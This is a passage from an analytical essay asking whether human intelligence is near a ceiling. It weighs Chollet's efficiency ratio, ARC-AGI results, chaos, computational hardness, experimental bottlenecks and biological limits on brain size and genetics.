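Chollet's argument would limit the quality of thinking itself. In posts quoted in Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, he describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, more polishing makes very little difference.

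The ratio comes from his 2019 paper. In simplified form it is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is the share of a task's solution that the best account of the training examples leaves unexplained. It is zero if memorising the examples is enough. Priors are the share of the solution built into the system from the start. Experience is the relevant information the system receives while learning, including anything it has to receive again because it failed to retain it. The full formula also weights each course of training the system might receive by its probability, as the online notes *chollet general intelligence test* explain.

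Suppose a task has a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 and two learners both start with priors of 0.1. One needs 0.3 units of experience to reach the required skill, so its ratio of difficulty to priors plus experience is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3), or 1.5. The other needs 1.1 units, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 1.1), or 0.5. On this task the first learner is three times as intelligent, even though both end up equally skilled.

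A guessing game shows why intelligence might have a bound. One player picks a number from 1 to 1,048,576, and the other has to find it with yes-or-no questions. Each answer can at best halve the possibilities, so no strategy can guarantee success in fewer than 20 questions. A child can play perfectly by always asking whether the number is in the upper half of those remaining, and a superintelligence would also need 20 questions to guarantee success.

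The bound is much harder to locate for learning physics or a language. Chollet measures all the quantities in his ratio by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a given result, and no general procedure can find that length. We also don't have a full list of what evolution built into the brain. His claim that smart people are close to the bound is therefore a conjecture, since no one has calculated the bound.

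A year earlier, Smith had similarly suggested that humans might be close to the theoretical maximum in a few specialities, such as finding patterns in sparse data and forming judgements from them. His example is the mathematician Terence Tao, who seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics but would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person when choosing a place for lunch. But there may be very little to get right about lunch, so the example may show a limit of the task rather than of Tao's mind.

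Even a proven bound on the ratio would apply to only one aspect of intelligence. Gurevich's *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficiency in acquiring skills is a manifestation of intelligence but expresses doubt that the everyday notion reduces to it.

### Optimal for which problems?

The blogger Alex Towell agrees with Chollet that people learn very efficiently from small amounts of data, but he denies that this makes human intelligence near-optimal in general. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he appeals to the no-free-lunch theorem, which the mathematician David Wolpert proved in several versions in the 1990s. Under the theorem, all learning methods do equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely.

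For example, there are 16 possible sequences of four digits in which each digit is 0 or 1. Suppose a learner sees the first three digits and has to guess the last. For each of the eight possible openings, one sequence continues with a 0 and one with a 1, so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other. A learner who always guesses that the last digit matches the third gets eight of the 16 right. One who always guesses that it differs also gets eight, and one who flips a coin gets eight on average.

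Towell argues that evolution fitted human thinking to the problems our ancestors faced, such as keeping track of a few companions or combining a few steps in making a tool. He says the theorem guarantees that we do badly outside that range, but it guarantees much less. The learners tie only because the example gives equal weight to all 16 sequences, including the ones with no pattern. If digits in the real world usually repeat, the learner that expects repetition will keep winning, and the sequences on which it would lose may hardly ever occur. So the theorem allows one mind to be better than another at every problem either will ever meet, and allows human thinking to be close to the best for our universe.

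The theorem does rule out a learner that is best in every conceivable world, and Chollet used it for that purpose in an earlier essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Mind Matters (2018) quotes the essay, in which he cites the theorem as proof that there is no such thing as general intelligence. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky asks more generally how the power of a cognitive system grows with more resources and further optimisation. The theorem can't settle that question, because it averages over all conceivable worlds and Yudkowsky is asking about ours.

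Towell argues more convincingly that any optimum depends on which problems are chosen, and Chollet's own formula averages over a chosen set of tasks. People could be close to the bound on the tasks they usually set each other and far from it on others. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, similarly question whether humans are truly general. If we are specialists, a high score in our own speciality is weak evidence about how much room for improvement there is elsewhere.

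Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, makes a more radical objection. According to The New Atlantis's summary of his essay, he says intelligence has no single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. If he is right, "near the optimum" is meaningless too, because it also depends on a single scale. His objection therefore doesn't favour Chollet over people who expect superintelligence.

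Kelly's argument would probably also rule out calling people more intelligent than squirrels, since squirrels can relocate large numbers of buried nuts and most people could not. Yet hardly anyone doubts that people are more intelligent. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) defends this ordinary use of the word on the grounds that intelligence is a fuzzy concept, as all concepts are. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, agree with Kelly that intelligence is not a simple quantity but maintain that there are levels AI has not reached. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman insight with errors few people would make, which is another reason to judge task by task how far AI can surpass people.

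### Can a notebook replace a larger working memory?

Chollet accepts that machines will have advantages besides intelligence, including faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he thinks people can get most of these from external tools. A notebook or database stores information exactly, and a computer can do arithmetic far faster than a brain.

Towell replies that notes store information without relating it. Working memory is what a person can keep in mind and think about at one moment, and he uses the traditional estimate of about seven items. Someone can write down 500 variables and look up any of them, but still has to think about them a few at a time. The variables form a manageable 124,750 pairs but about 1.5 million billion groups of seven, and examining one group a second would take some 47 million years. Towell adds that some patterns exist only in all 500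 variables together, so they would not show up in any group of seven.

That last point is right, but it doesn't follow that people can't find such patterns. If a lamp lights up whenever an odd number of 500 switches are on, and each switch is set by a coin toss, looking at any 499 of them gives no clue about the lamp. Yet a child who knows the rule can predict whether the lamp will light by counting the switches that are on. The rule is hard to discover because no small group of switches would suggest it. People can also pack many facts into one concept, as a physicist does with "temperature", which summarises the motion of an enormous number of molecules. Notation and concepts greatly extend what working memory can handle when a problem has a simple structure that someone can find.

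Some problems may have no such structure. Towell's example is protein folding, where the final shape depends on how many parts of a long chain affect one another. Scientists worked on it for decades with supercomputers before AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, learned to predict the shapes of many proteins accurately. Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, uses the term "cloud laws" for regularities that are too complex for a person to grasp but that a machine could exploit. Language may be an example, since language models now write fluently even though researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind it with little success. Adding more people might not help much, because each can pass on only what they can make others understand. If there are many cloud laws, Smith says, Chollet is wrong about what groups of people with ordinary tools can do.

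Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is a tool that people built, but if every machine counts as a human tool, his claim is true by definition, because humans with tools can then do whatever machines can do. A more informative test is what people could do with tools that leave the thinking to them. People using notebooks, databases and conventional software didn't solve protein folding.

### What would show that people learn near the bound?

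The most direct evidence would be a comparison between people and an ideal learner on tasks where researchers can calculate the ideal answer. The psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum published such a comparison in 2006. They asked people to predict, for example, a film's total earnings from its earnings so far, or a man's lifespan from his current age. For most of the questions, the typical answer was close to the best prediction anyone could make from the real statistics.

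This gives Chollet some support, but the typical answer came from a group. Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei showed in 2008 that a group's answers could look about as good even if each member remembered only a couple of relevant cases. The questions were also about familiar matters that people had had years to learn about. To test Chollet's claim, researchers would need to give people an unfamiliar problem and measure how much information each person used before solving it.

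Another approach is to replace the human standard with a mathematical one. Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues have designed such a test for language models, which he explains in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026). The standard is a system that picks out the key features of data without error and predicts everything that isn't random. Zenil calls such a system superintelligent and says that humans, by definition, cannot be. The standard could be useful for measuring how far people fall short, but the claim that they do is only an assumption built into the definition.

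### The ARC puzzles

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, to test how well people and machines deal with unfamiliar problems. Hackett's *The biggest mistake in AI research* describes each puzzle as several pairs of grids, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. In the last pair the second grid is empty, and the solver has to work out the rule from the other pairs and fill in that grid.

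Towell puts the human score on the original puzzles at about 85%. He counts it in Chollet's favour that AI systems do much worse despite having far more data and computing power. This is out of date, because in 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per puzzle. Chollet has never claimed that these puzzles are hard. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), he says that passing the first version of the test shows more than memorised skill but very little about how close a system is to human intelligence.

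ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, uses small interactive games in place of grids. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the goal and the controls. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. The foundation's reports, *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, give these results for 2026:

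| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard set-up | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter set-up | 99.9% |

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra come from the same day. The Standard set-up is the same for every company's models, and the foundation uses it to compare them. The Provider Adapter set-up includes features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the record of what it has seen and done so far. Changing the software around the model therefore changed the score by 37 percentage points, so neither score measures the model alone. The difference fits Chollet's view that external aids can make up for a weak memory, at least when the game is simple enough.

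A score near 100% would not show that machines have reached the same ceiling as people, because the test includes only games that humans can finish and so cannot reveal abilities that humans lack. The foundation says that humans can solve all the games, which means that at least some people finished each one. The developers showed each game to ten people, and usually five or more completed every level.

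The standard for efficiency is also fairly low. It is the second-lowest number of actions among the ten people who tried a game, and the developers recruited from the general public rather than choosing the ablest players. They say that even the best of the ten took far more actions than an ideal player would need on a first attempt. This is direct evidence that it is possible to learn something new more efficiently than ordinary people do, though an exceptional person might come much closer to the ideal.

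A machine's high score also doesn't mean that its ratio is high in Chollet's sense, because the ratio also depends on everything the machine learned in training. A more useful test of his conjecture would be to give the ablest people and the best machines the same new games, and compare both with the ideal first attempt. For that kind of learning, there would be good evidence for his conjecture if people were already within a few actions of the ideal, and it would be wrong if machines came to need half as many actions as the best people.

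## The case that the world limits what more intelligence can achieve

Even if minds far better than ours are possible, they might achieve little that we can't, because the limit may be in the tasks. Some events are too sensitive to tiny disturbances for anyone to predict, some problems take more computation than any computer could do, and some answers depend on facts that nobody has or that take years to collect. If most important tasks are like this, the practical ceiling could be close to human ability even if the theoretical ceiling is far above it.

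### Chaos and the limits of prediction

In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the state of every object, and so could calculate the whole future. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that no mind in our universe could do this, because many systems are chaotic. In a chaotic system, a small error in what is known about the present grows exponentially until the forecast is useless.

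Suppose the error starts at e and doubles at a fixed interval T. After a time t it is:

error = e × 2^(t/T)

The forecast is useful until the error reaches some size E, which depends on what the forecast is for. Solving for the time at which this happens gives the prediction horizon:

horizon = T × log₂(E/e)

Better measurement makes e smaller, but the horizon grows slowly because e is inside the logarithm. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten doubling intervals to the horizon, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. The table compares a chaotic system with one where the error grows in proportion to time, as when a drifting spacecraft's speed is slightly misjudged. Both forecasts initially last ten days.

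| Improvement in measurement | Horizon if errors double every day | Horizon if errors grow in proportion to time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 times | 20 days | 27 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 30 days | 27,000 years |

Weather is the standard example. Heninger and Johnson say that beyond about ten days, atmospheric simulations do worse than a guess based on the location's historical climate. Short-range forecasts have improved at a steady rate, which Heninger and Johnson suspect is because computing power has grown exponentially while each extra day has become exponentially harder to predict. If so, a superintelligence might extend forecasts by some days, but not by years.

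Precision also has a limit, since Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some error at the scale of atoms. An error the width of an atom grows to a metre in about 33 doublings, or about half a minute in a system where errors double every second.

Some facts about chaotic systems are predictable. We can't predict whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, for example, but we know how often it rains there in July. A superintelligence might be better than us at finding such statistical patterns. But in some systems even the statistics are unpredictable, because they change chaotically or depend on the system's exact starting state.

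Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable too. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but no one knows to what extent the whole brain does. If it does, even a superintelligence would find it hard to control a person precisely for long. They add that brain emulation might require simulating proteins or even atoms. That would be a serious problem if the copy had to think the same thoughts as a particular person at the same moments. It may matter less for an emulated scientist, who would only have to think as well as the original, and random noise could perhaps replace the exact fluctuations in the original brain.

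### Steering instead of predicting

Someone who wants a particular result may not need a long forecast. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern cites a remark that the physicist Freeman Dyson attributed to von Neumann, who lectured on the weather around 1950. The remark was that we would predict stable processes and control unstable ones.

Repeated short forecasts, with corrections in between, can replace a long one. A person balancing a broom on one hand can't predict which way it will lean in a minute, but can keep it upright by watching it and moving the hand. An error of one millimetre that doubles every second will reach a metre in ten seconds. If someone measures the error every second and corrects it to within a millimetre, it will never get much above two millimetres.

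Instability can even reduce the effort needed to steer a system, because a small push grows in the same way as a small error. In the early 1980s, NASA used small engine burns and several passes of the Moon to send an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet that its designers had not planned for it to visit. People can also make the forecast matter less, as a farmer does by building a greenhouse.

Steering a chaotic system requires frequent measurements and the power to make corrections. No one has enough of either to steer the atmosphere, and in politics or business other people may resist the corrections. Chaos puts a low ceiling on how far ahead anyone can predict particular events. But it limits what a mind can achieve only when success depends on such a prediction and the mind can neither steer events nor prepare for several outcomes.

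### Problems that take too much computation

In the travelling salesman problem, someone has to visit a number of cities and return home by the shortest route. With ten cities there are 181,440 routes, and with 20 there are about 61 million billion. Good methods don't check every route, but every known method that guarantees the shortest one takes exponentially longer in the worst case as the number of cities grows.

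Computer scientists call this problem NP-hard. A quick general method for any NP-hard problem would give a quick method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Quick" here means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. Most computer scientists believe no quick general method exists for any NP-hard problem, though nobody has proved it.

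Suppose a computer can just manage a problem of size 100. What it could manage with more computing power depends on how the number of steps grows:

| Steps needed for size n | With 1,000 times the power | With 1,000,000 times the power |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 3,162 | 100,000 |
| n³ | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2^n | 110 | 120 |

The last row is the strongest evidence for a low ceiling. A million times the computing power adds only 20 to the size of the largest problem that can be solved, for the same reason that better measurement extends the forecast of a chaotic system so little.

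The writer Ramez Naam used this kind of scaling to argue against runaway self-improvement. Suppose designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of effort, and the team that builds an AI has an intelligence of 1. If the AI is twice as intelligent as the team and can supply twice the effort, it can design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.4, which is 70% of its own level. Gwern replies that the AI could do better by copying itself. It could also work for longer or use more computers, so Naam's model shows diminishing returns from a fixed amount of effort rather than a ceiling on intelligence.

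Gwern also disputes the more general argument that computational hardness will prevent AI from achieving much more than people do. This argument assumes that most important tasks are computationally hard, that a better mind can solve only slightly larger versions of them, that solving these larger versions brings only slightly greater rewards, and that these gains never add up to much. He thinks each assumption is doubtful or false.

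NP-hardness concerns methods that give an exact answer in every case, including the worst. Many real cases are much easier. Programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and one planning program solved a problem with almost 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds, excluding setup time. Naam's examples of hard problems included protein folding, where AlphaFold has since done well. Natural proteins have to fold reliably inside cells, so the worst cases of the mathematical problem may be rare among them.

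An approximate answer is often good enough. For a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, researchers found a route at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. On a 10,000-kilometre journey, that error would add less than five kilometres.

The theory also ignores constant factors. A method that takes 5n² steps is in the same class as one that takes 5,000n² steps, although it is a thousand times faster. Gwern infers that two minds could face the same scaling and still differ greatly in what they can do. He suggests that better code and hardware might let a mind handle problems two or ten times as large. The table supports this when the number of steps grows as n² or n³, but not when it grows as 2^n.

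Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a more extreme example of a hard problem. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game could go in roughly 4 × 10^88 ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. But chess programs play far better than people while examining only a minute fraction of these. Heylighen himself explains that language models avoid a similar explosion of possibilities by considering only plausible next words. His example is a good argument that no mind could work out every consequence of every action, but a mind can be much better than ours without doing that.

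Complexity theorists can fairly object that Gwern makes hardness sound too easy to avoid. Many problems are hard in practice as well as in theory. Airlines work hard on their flight schedules and probably still don't find the best ones. Even a computer the size of the galaxy might be unable to work out who would win from a random Go position if both sides played perfectly. Gwern lists randomised methods as one way round hardness, but most theorists believe they can't make a hard problem quick. He also mentions quantum computers when he discusses constant factors, but their advantage is that the number of steps grows more slowly on certain tasks, and each step is slower.

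Encryption is useful because some problems are hard to solve. A common type of key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion trillion of them every second would need about 11 million years to get through them all. Gwern replies that spies rarely have to try every key. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe how the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post, planted hardware in them and tapped cables. A superintelligence might do the same, but it would need physical access or for somebody to make a mistake, and people can take precautions against both.

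Gwern's best argument is that small advantages can have large effects when they compound. In 2016, the leading chess program was rated 476 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak, which implies an expected score of 94% per game. If no games were drawn, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. That is a large advantage, but much smaller ones also compound. A player who wins 55% of games would win about 84% of 101-game matches and more than 99.9% of 1,001-game matches.

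This works because the player only has to beat an opponent. It also applies to business and war, where being slightly better than a rival can be worth a great deal. It applies less well to curing a disease, which doesn't get easier when one research group is slightly better than another. A mind could therefore dominate us while making only modest progress on the hardest scientific problems.

### Missing information

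People can make many mistakes at a task and still be close to the practical ceiling, if those mistakes come from randomness in the events themselves. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call this "irreducible error" in *AI as Normal Technology*, and argue that many real-world tasks are like this. They accept that AI is far better than people at chess, but expect few real-world tasks to resemble it.

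Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says f, the expected score is:

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

No forecaster can reduce the first term. If the true probability is 70%, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average and someone who says 60% scores 0.22. Both are often wrong, but the second could improve by only 0.01 on average.

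Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)" or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They mainly mean teams of humans, especially teams with simple automated tools. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a later response, calls the predictions "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified", while Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* puts AI forecasters close to the best humans but not yet past them.

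AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes both predictions to dispute them. It accepts that some error is irreducible but argues that there is no reason to expect that limit at the human level. People also differ so much that there is no single human level. In 1980, an observer might have taken professional pundits as the limit of forecasting ability. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters" who did better than the pundits, and the forecasting site Metaculus developed ways of combining many people's forecasts that did better than individuals. The same reasoning suggests that the best human persuader is unlikely to be the best possible one.

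This history is a good reason to distrust claims that the current record is the limit. But records also keep being broken as performance approaches a limit, by a smaller margin each time. AI Futures Project concedes that there may not be much room left to improve in forecasting.

The irreducible part of the error also depends on what the forecaster knows. A candidate who seems 70% likely to win based on public polls might seem 95% likely to someone with an accurate survey of every marginal district. The Brier score of a perfect forecaster would then fall from 0.21 to about 0.05. A more intelligent forecaster might find such information or notice its significance, so the limit today's evidence places on forecasting isn't permanent.

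Heylighen argues that extra reasoning brings diminishing returns in societies, markets and ecosystems because reliable information about them is limited. For example, crime statistics may show roughly where and when crimes are likely, but no system could predict exactly who will commit which crime and when, because nobody has minute-by-minute data on each person's feelings and circumstances. That is surely true, but the rough pattern might still help a city reduce crime.

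He also thinks an AI can't gain a much broader understanding of the world by working on itself, which is plausible. His claim that good data is best collected by people with the help of AI and instruments is weaker, since an AI could operate many of the same instruments, and he doesn't show that people must remain better at choosing what to measure.

### Learning from slow experiments

Collecting new information can also be slow or dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly companies could put them on real roads. They expect even tighter limits in medicine and economic policy, where learning something new may require experiments on people.

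AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. A machine that learned as much from each hour would need far fewer hours of dangerous practice. The comparison understates what the machine would have to know beforehand, because a teenager has already spent some 16 years learning how objects and people move. But the machine could learn much of that safely from video or simulations, and only what it had to learn on the road would be slow.

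In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes a general way to think about these limits. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from hiring another pilot. He suggests asking in the same way about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter would help with a particular task, and over what period. He lists five things that could hold a very intelligent system back:

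- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and one experiment often has to finish before the next can begin.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. A system that respected them would have to wait, even where they were inefficient.
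- Physical laws rule some things out, such as travelling faster than light.

Their effect on speed is easy to calculate. If thinking takes up a share s of a project's time, and becomes k times faster while everything else stays the same, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

A ten-year project that consists of five years of thinking and five years of experiments would still take five years if the thinking took no time.

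| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thought is 10 times faster | If 1,000 times faster | If infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

When experiments take up half of a project's time, a scientist who thinks ten times faster gets almost all of the time savings that faster thinking can provide. One who thinks 1,000 times faster would finish only slightly sooner.

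### Fewer and better experiments

The calculation assumes that a better mind would run the same experiments. Suppose the five years of experimental work consist of ten six-month experiments. A scientist who could get the same answer from two of them would need only one year, and the whole project would be ten times faster than before. Amodei expects AI to help in this way, by designing better experiments and learning more from each result.

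Amodei also distinguishes the short run from the long run. A very intelligent system might at first have to wait for animal experiments, then develop a way to get the same information from cells in a dish. It could also help build a bigger particle accelerator or find ways to simplify clinical trials. One commenter in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks Amodei still gives the bottlenecks too much weight, and doubts that anyone can confidently rule out ways to speed them up or get round them. That doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't show that such ways exist or how long they would take to find.

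Amodei thinks the returns to intelligence are high for the discoveries that matter most in biology, such as new methods of editing genes or observing cells. He estimates that biologists make about one such discovery a year and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He believes that many more talented researchers could increase the rate at least tenfold. Part of his evidence is that a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill. But this could also happen because early success brings money, equipment and good students, so it is weaker evidence than he implies.

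The choice of experiments can matter a great deal. In the guessing game with 1,048,576 numbers, a player who tried one number at a time would need more than half a million questions on average instead of 20. If each question were a six-month experiment, even 20 would take ten years one after another. But the player could number the possibilities from zero, write each number in 20 binary digits, and ask whether each digit of the answer is a 1. None of these questions depends on the answer to another, so a scientist with enough laboratories could run all 20 experiments at once and finish in six months.

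Research often has to be done in sequence, because one result determines which experiment is worth doing next, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Individual experiments can also be slow. Finding out what a drug does to people after ten years takes ten years, unless someone discovers an earlier sign that reliably predicts the long-term effect.

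## How far the human brain is from biological and physical limits

A human brain has to grow from a single cell, fit through the mother's pelvis at birth and run on the food a person can eat. Machines have none of these constraints, so the best possible mind could be far more intelligent than the best possible human brain.

### What limits the size of a brain

Over about three million years, the braincase in our lineage tripled in volume, from roughly 450 to 1,350 millilitres, though *Messing with the mind* points out that bodies grew too. Several things might stop it from growing further:

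- Energy. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, according to *Econeurobiology and brain development in children*.
- Heat. The brain gives off about 15 watts inside a well-insulated skull, and the blood has to carry that heat away.
- Birth. A wider pelvis would make room for a bigger head, but it would also make walking upright less efficient.
- Development. A bigger brain takes longer to grow, which delays reproduction.
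- Wiring. More neurons need more connections, and signals take longer to cross a bigger brain.

Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, argues that wiring limits the brain before energy supply or heat does. The heart could evolve to pump more blood, which would supply more energy and remove more heat. He cites calculations that the brain could grow to at least ten times its present size before either energy or heat alone limited it. Brains can also do more of their growing after birth, so size at birth need not limit adult size.

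Wiring is a harder limit to get around. If each of U units sends a fibre to every other, they need U(U − 1) fibres, which is 90 for 10 units and 9,900 for 100. Brains avoid most of this wiring by connecting each unit to only some of the others. Hofman estimates that each module of the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, connects to about a thousand others, and that a signal takes about two steps to travel between modules. Even so, wiring takes up a larger share of larger brains. It fills 22% of a monkey's 100 cm³ brain and about a third of a human's, and Hofman projects that it would fill about half of a 3,000 cm³ brain. Thicker fibres carry signals faster but take up more space.

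Hofman concludes that a brain of our design would reach its greatest processing capacity at about 3,500 cm³, two to three times today's volume, and estimates that modern humans have about two thirds of that capacity. In his model, the parts below the cortex grow with the brain up to that size, then shrink to make room, and would disappear at about 8,750 cm³. He also reports a 1995 calculation by Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick, in which the best volume is about twice today's and humans are 20–30% below the best performance. By their figures, an ideal brain of our type would process only 1.25 to 1.43 times as much as ours.

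Hofman infers that we have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence. The models don't support such a broad claim, because processing capacity is not the same as intelligence. Elephant brains weigh 4 to 5 kilograms, while Einstein's weighed about 1.23 kilograms, a little less than the average man's. Among people, brain size and test scores are only weakly related. Brain size therefore doesn't explain Einstein's intelligence, and a model that keeps the brain's design fixed can't show how much a better design would add.

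### Did evolution reach diminishing returns?

Humans spread across the planet largely because of their intelligence, but natural selection could still have stopped raising it well below the level that would be best for the whole group or for doing physics. Selection favours traits that leave an individual with more surviving descendants. Someone with a slightly better brain had to find extra food for it, while her neighbours could copy her inventions without needing the extra food. And hardly anyone did physics until a few centuries ago, so selection had little chance to favour people who were good at it.

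Trade-offs may be another reason why we aren't more intelligent already. Small chemical changes can improve memory in mice, so why hasn't evolution made such changes in us? Perhaps more of a good thing eventually does harm. Suppose someone is picking berries, and the easy ones go first, so that after t minutes at a bush she has 100(1 − e^(−0.6t)) of them. The walk to the next bush takes five minutes. Her overall rate is:

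berries per minute = 100(1 − e^(−0.6t)) ÷ (t + 5)

In one example, a forager picks 7.5 berries a minute if she leaves each bush after one minute, 10.4 if she leaves after three, and 6.7 if she stays for ten. More persistence would help a person who gives up after one minute but harm a person who already leaves after three. People face the same problem when thinking, because they have to decide when to drop one idea and try another.

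Some drug experiments fit this pattern. Randall, Shneerson and File found in 2005 that modafinil, which promotes wakefulness, improved performance in people with lower IQs but not in those with higher ones. In a 2009 experiment by Farah and colleagues, an amphetamine helped weak performers on a word-association task and made strong performers worse.

Being better at one thing can also mean being worse at another. The Russian neuropsychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii whose memory seemed to have no limit. But Shereshevskii was bad at remembering faces, because he noticed every change of expression.

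This is good evidence that a pill won't make anyone a genius, but weaker evidence that human thinking is near a ceiling, because drugs are crude tools and Shereshevskii was one unusual man. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) notes that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. We would expect the opposite if gains in one ability usually weakened the rest.

Sotala's more general reply to arguments from biology is that the brain's constraints have nothing to do with how useful more intelligence would be. These constraints include the size of the birth canal, the energy supply, slow nerve signals, the space taken up by wiring and the unreliable electrical parts of neurons. He sees no obvious reason why the gains from faster learning should stop at the level where biology limits us. He allows that returns may have been diminishing all along, while still being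 large enough for evolution to favor more intelligence.

His reply works well for the physical constraints, since the human pelvis doesn't limit the size of a machine, and a machine can draw far more power than a brain. It is weaker against trade-offs that come from the task. For example, a machine would also have to decide when to give up on an idea, though Sotala suggests it could follow several lines of thought at once and share what it learned between them.

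### Combining the best genes

In 2014, the physicist Stephen Hsu argued that ordinary human genetic variation is enough to produce a mind far more intelligent than any that has existed. Thousands of genetic differences between people each seem to have a tiny effect on intelligence, and everyone has the favourable version of some and the unfavourable version of others.

If there were 10,000 such places, each with an even chance of the favourable version, and every favourable version added the same small amount, a person's number of favourable versions would be like the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses. The average would be 5,000 and the standard deviation would be 50, which is half the square root of the number of tosses. Among the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, the highest count would be about 5,335, between six and seven standard deviations above average. A person with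 all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above average.

With n places, the best combination is √n standard deviations above average. At 15 IQ points per standard deviation, this gives:

| Places in the genome | Best combination, in standard deviations above average | In IQ points above average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 474 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,500 |

The table leaves out upbringing and luck. If genes accounted for only half the variation in IQ, the figure for 10,000 places would fall to about 71 standard deviations. Hsu doubted that IQ scores mean anything so far from the average, but he was confident that such a person would far surpass everyone who has ever lived.

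His argument assumes additivity, meaning that each variant adds the same amount whatever other variants a person has. Additivity is often a good approximation within the normal range, but the best combination is far outside that range. Applied to height, the same calculation produces a person more than seven metres taller than average, because geneticists have linked about 12,000 variants to height and one standard deviation is about seven centimetres. No human skeleton could support such a body, because weight grows with the cube of height while bone strength grows only with the square.

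Brains might have similar problems. Two variants that add connections might each help alone but together leave too little room for anything else. A variant that corrects a weakness in an average brain might do nothing for an exceptional one.

Breeding provides some support for Hsu, since farmers have moved animals' traits far outside their original range. When researchers raised a 1957 strain of chicken and a 2005 strain on the same feed, the 2005 birds weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks. However, fast-growing chickens are prone to lameness and heart failure. Hsu would still be right about the main point if additivity held for only the first ten of the 100 standard deviations, because the result would be someone more able than anyone who has lived.

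The favourable variants may improve the brain's design, or they may just leave it undamaged. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, compares people to a yard full of rocket cars, some of them very slow. Fixing a broken fuel tank may make a slow car fast in an afternoon, but only because somebody has already done the hard work of designing the car. The ease of the repair doesn't show how hard it would be to design a faster car.

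AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* explains why people would differ in this way wherever the ceiling was. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection takes time to remove them. In a simple case, the share of gene copies with a particular harmful mutation settles at about:

share = mutation rate ÷ reduction in carriers' number of children

If a mutation arises in one in 100,000 copies of a gene each generation and carriers have 1% fewer children, about one copy in 1,000 will eventually have it. Neither the mutation rate nor the 1% reduction depends on how much a designer could improve the brain.

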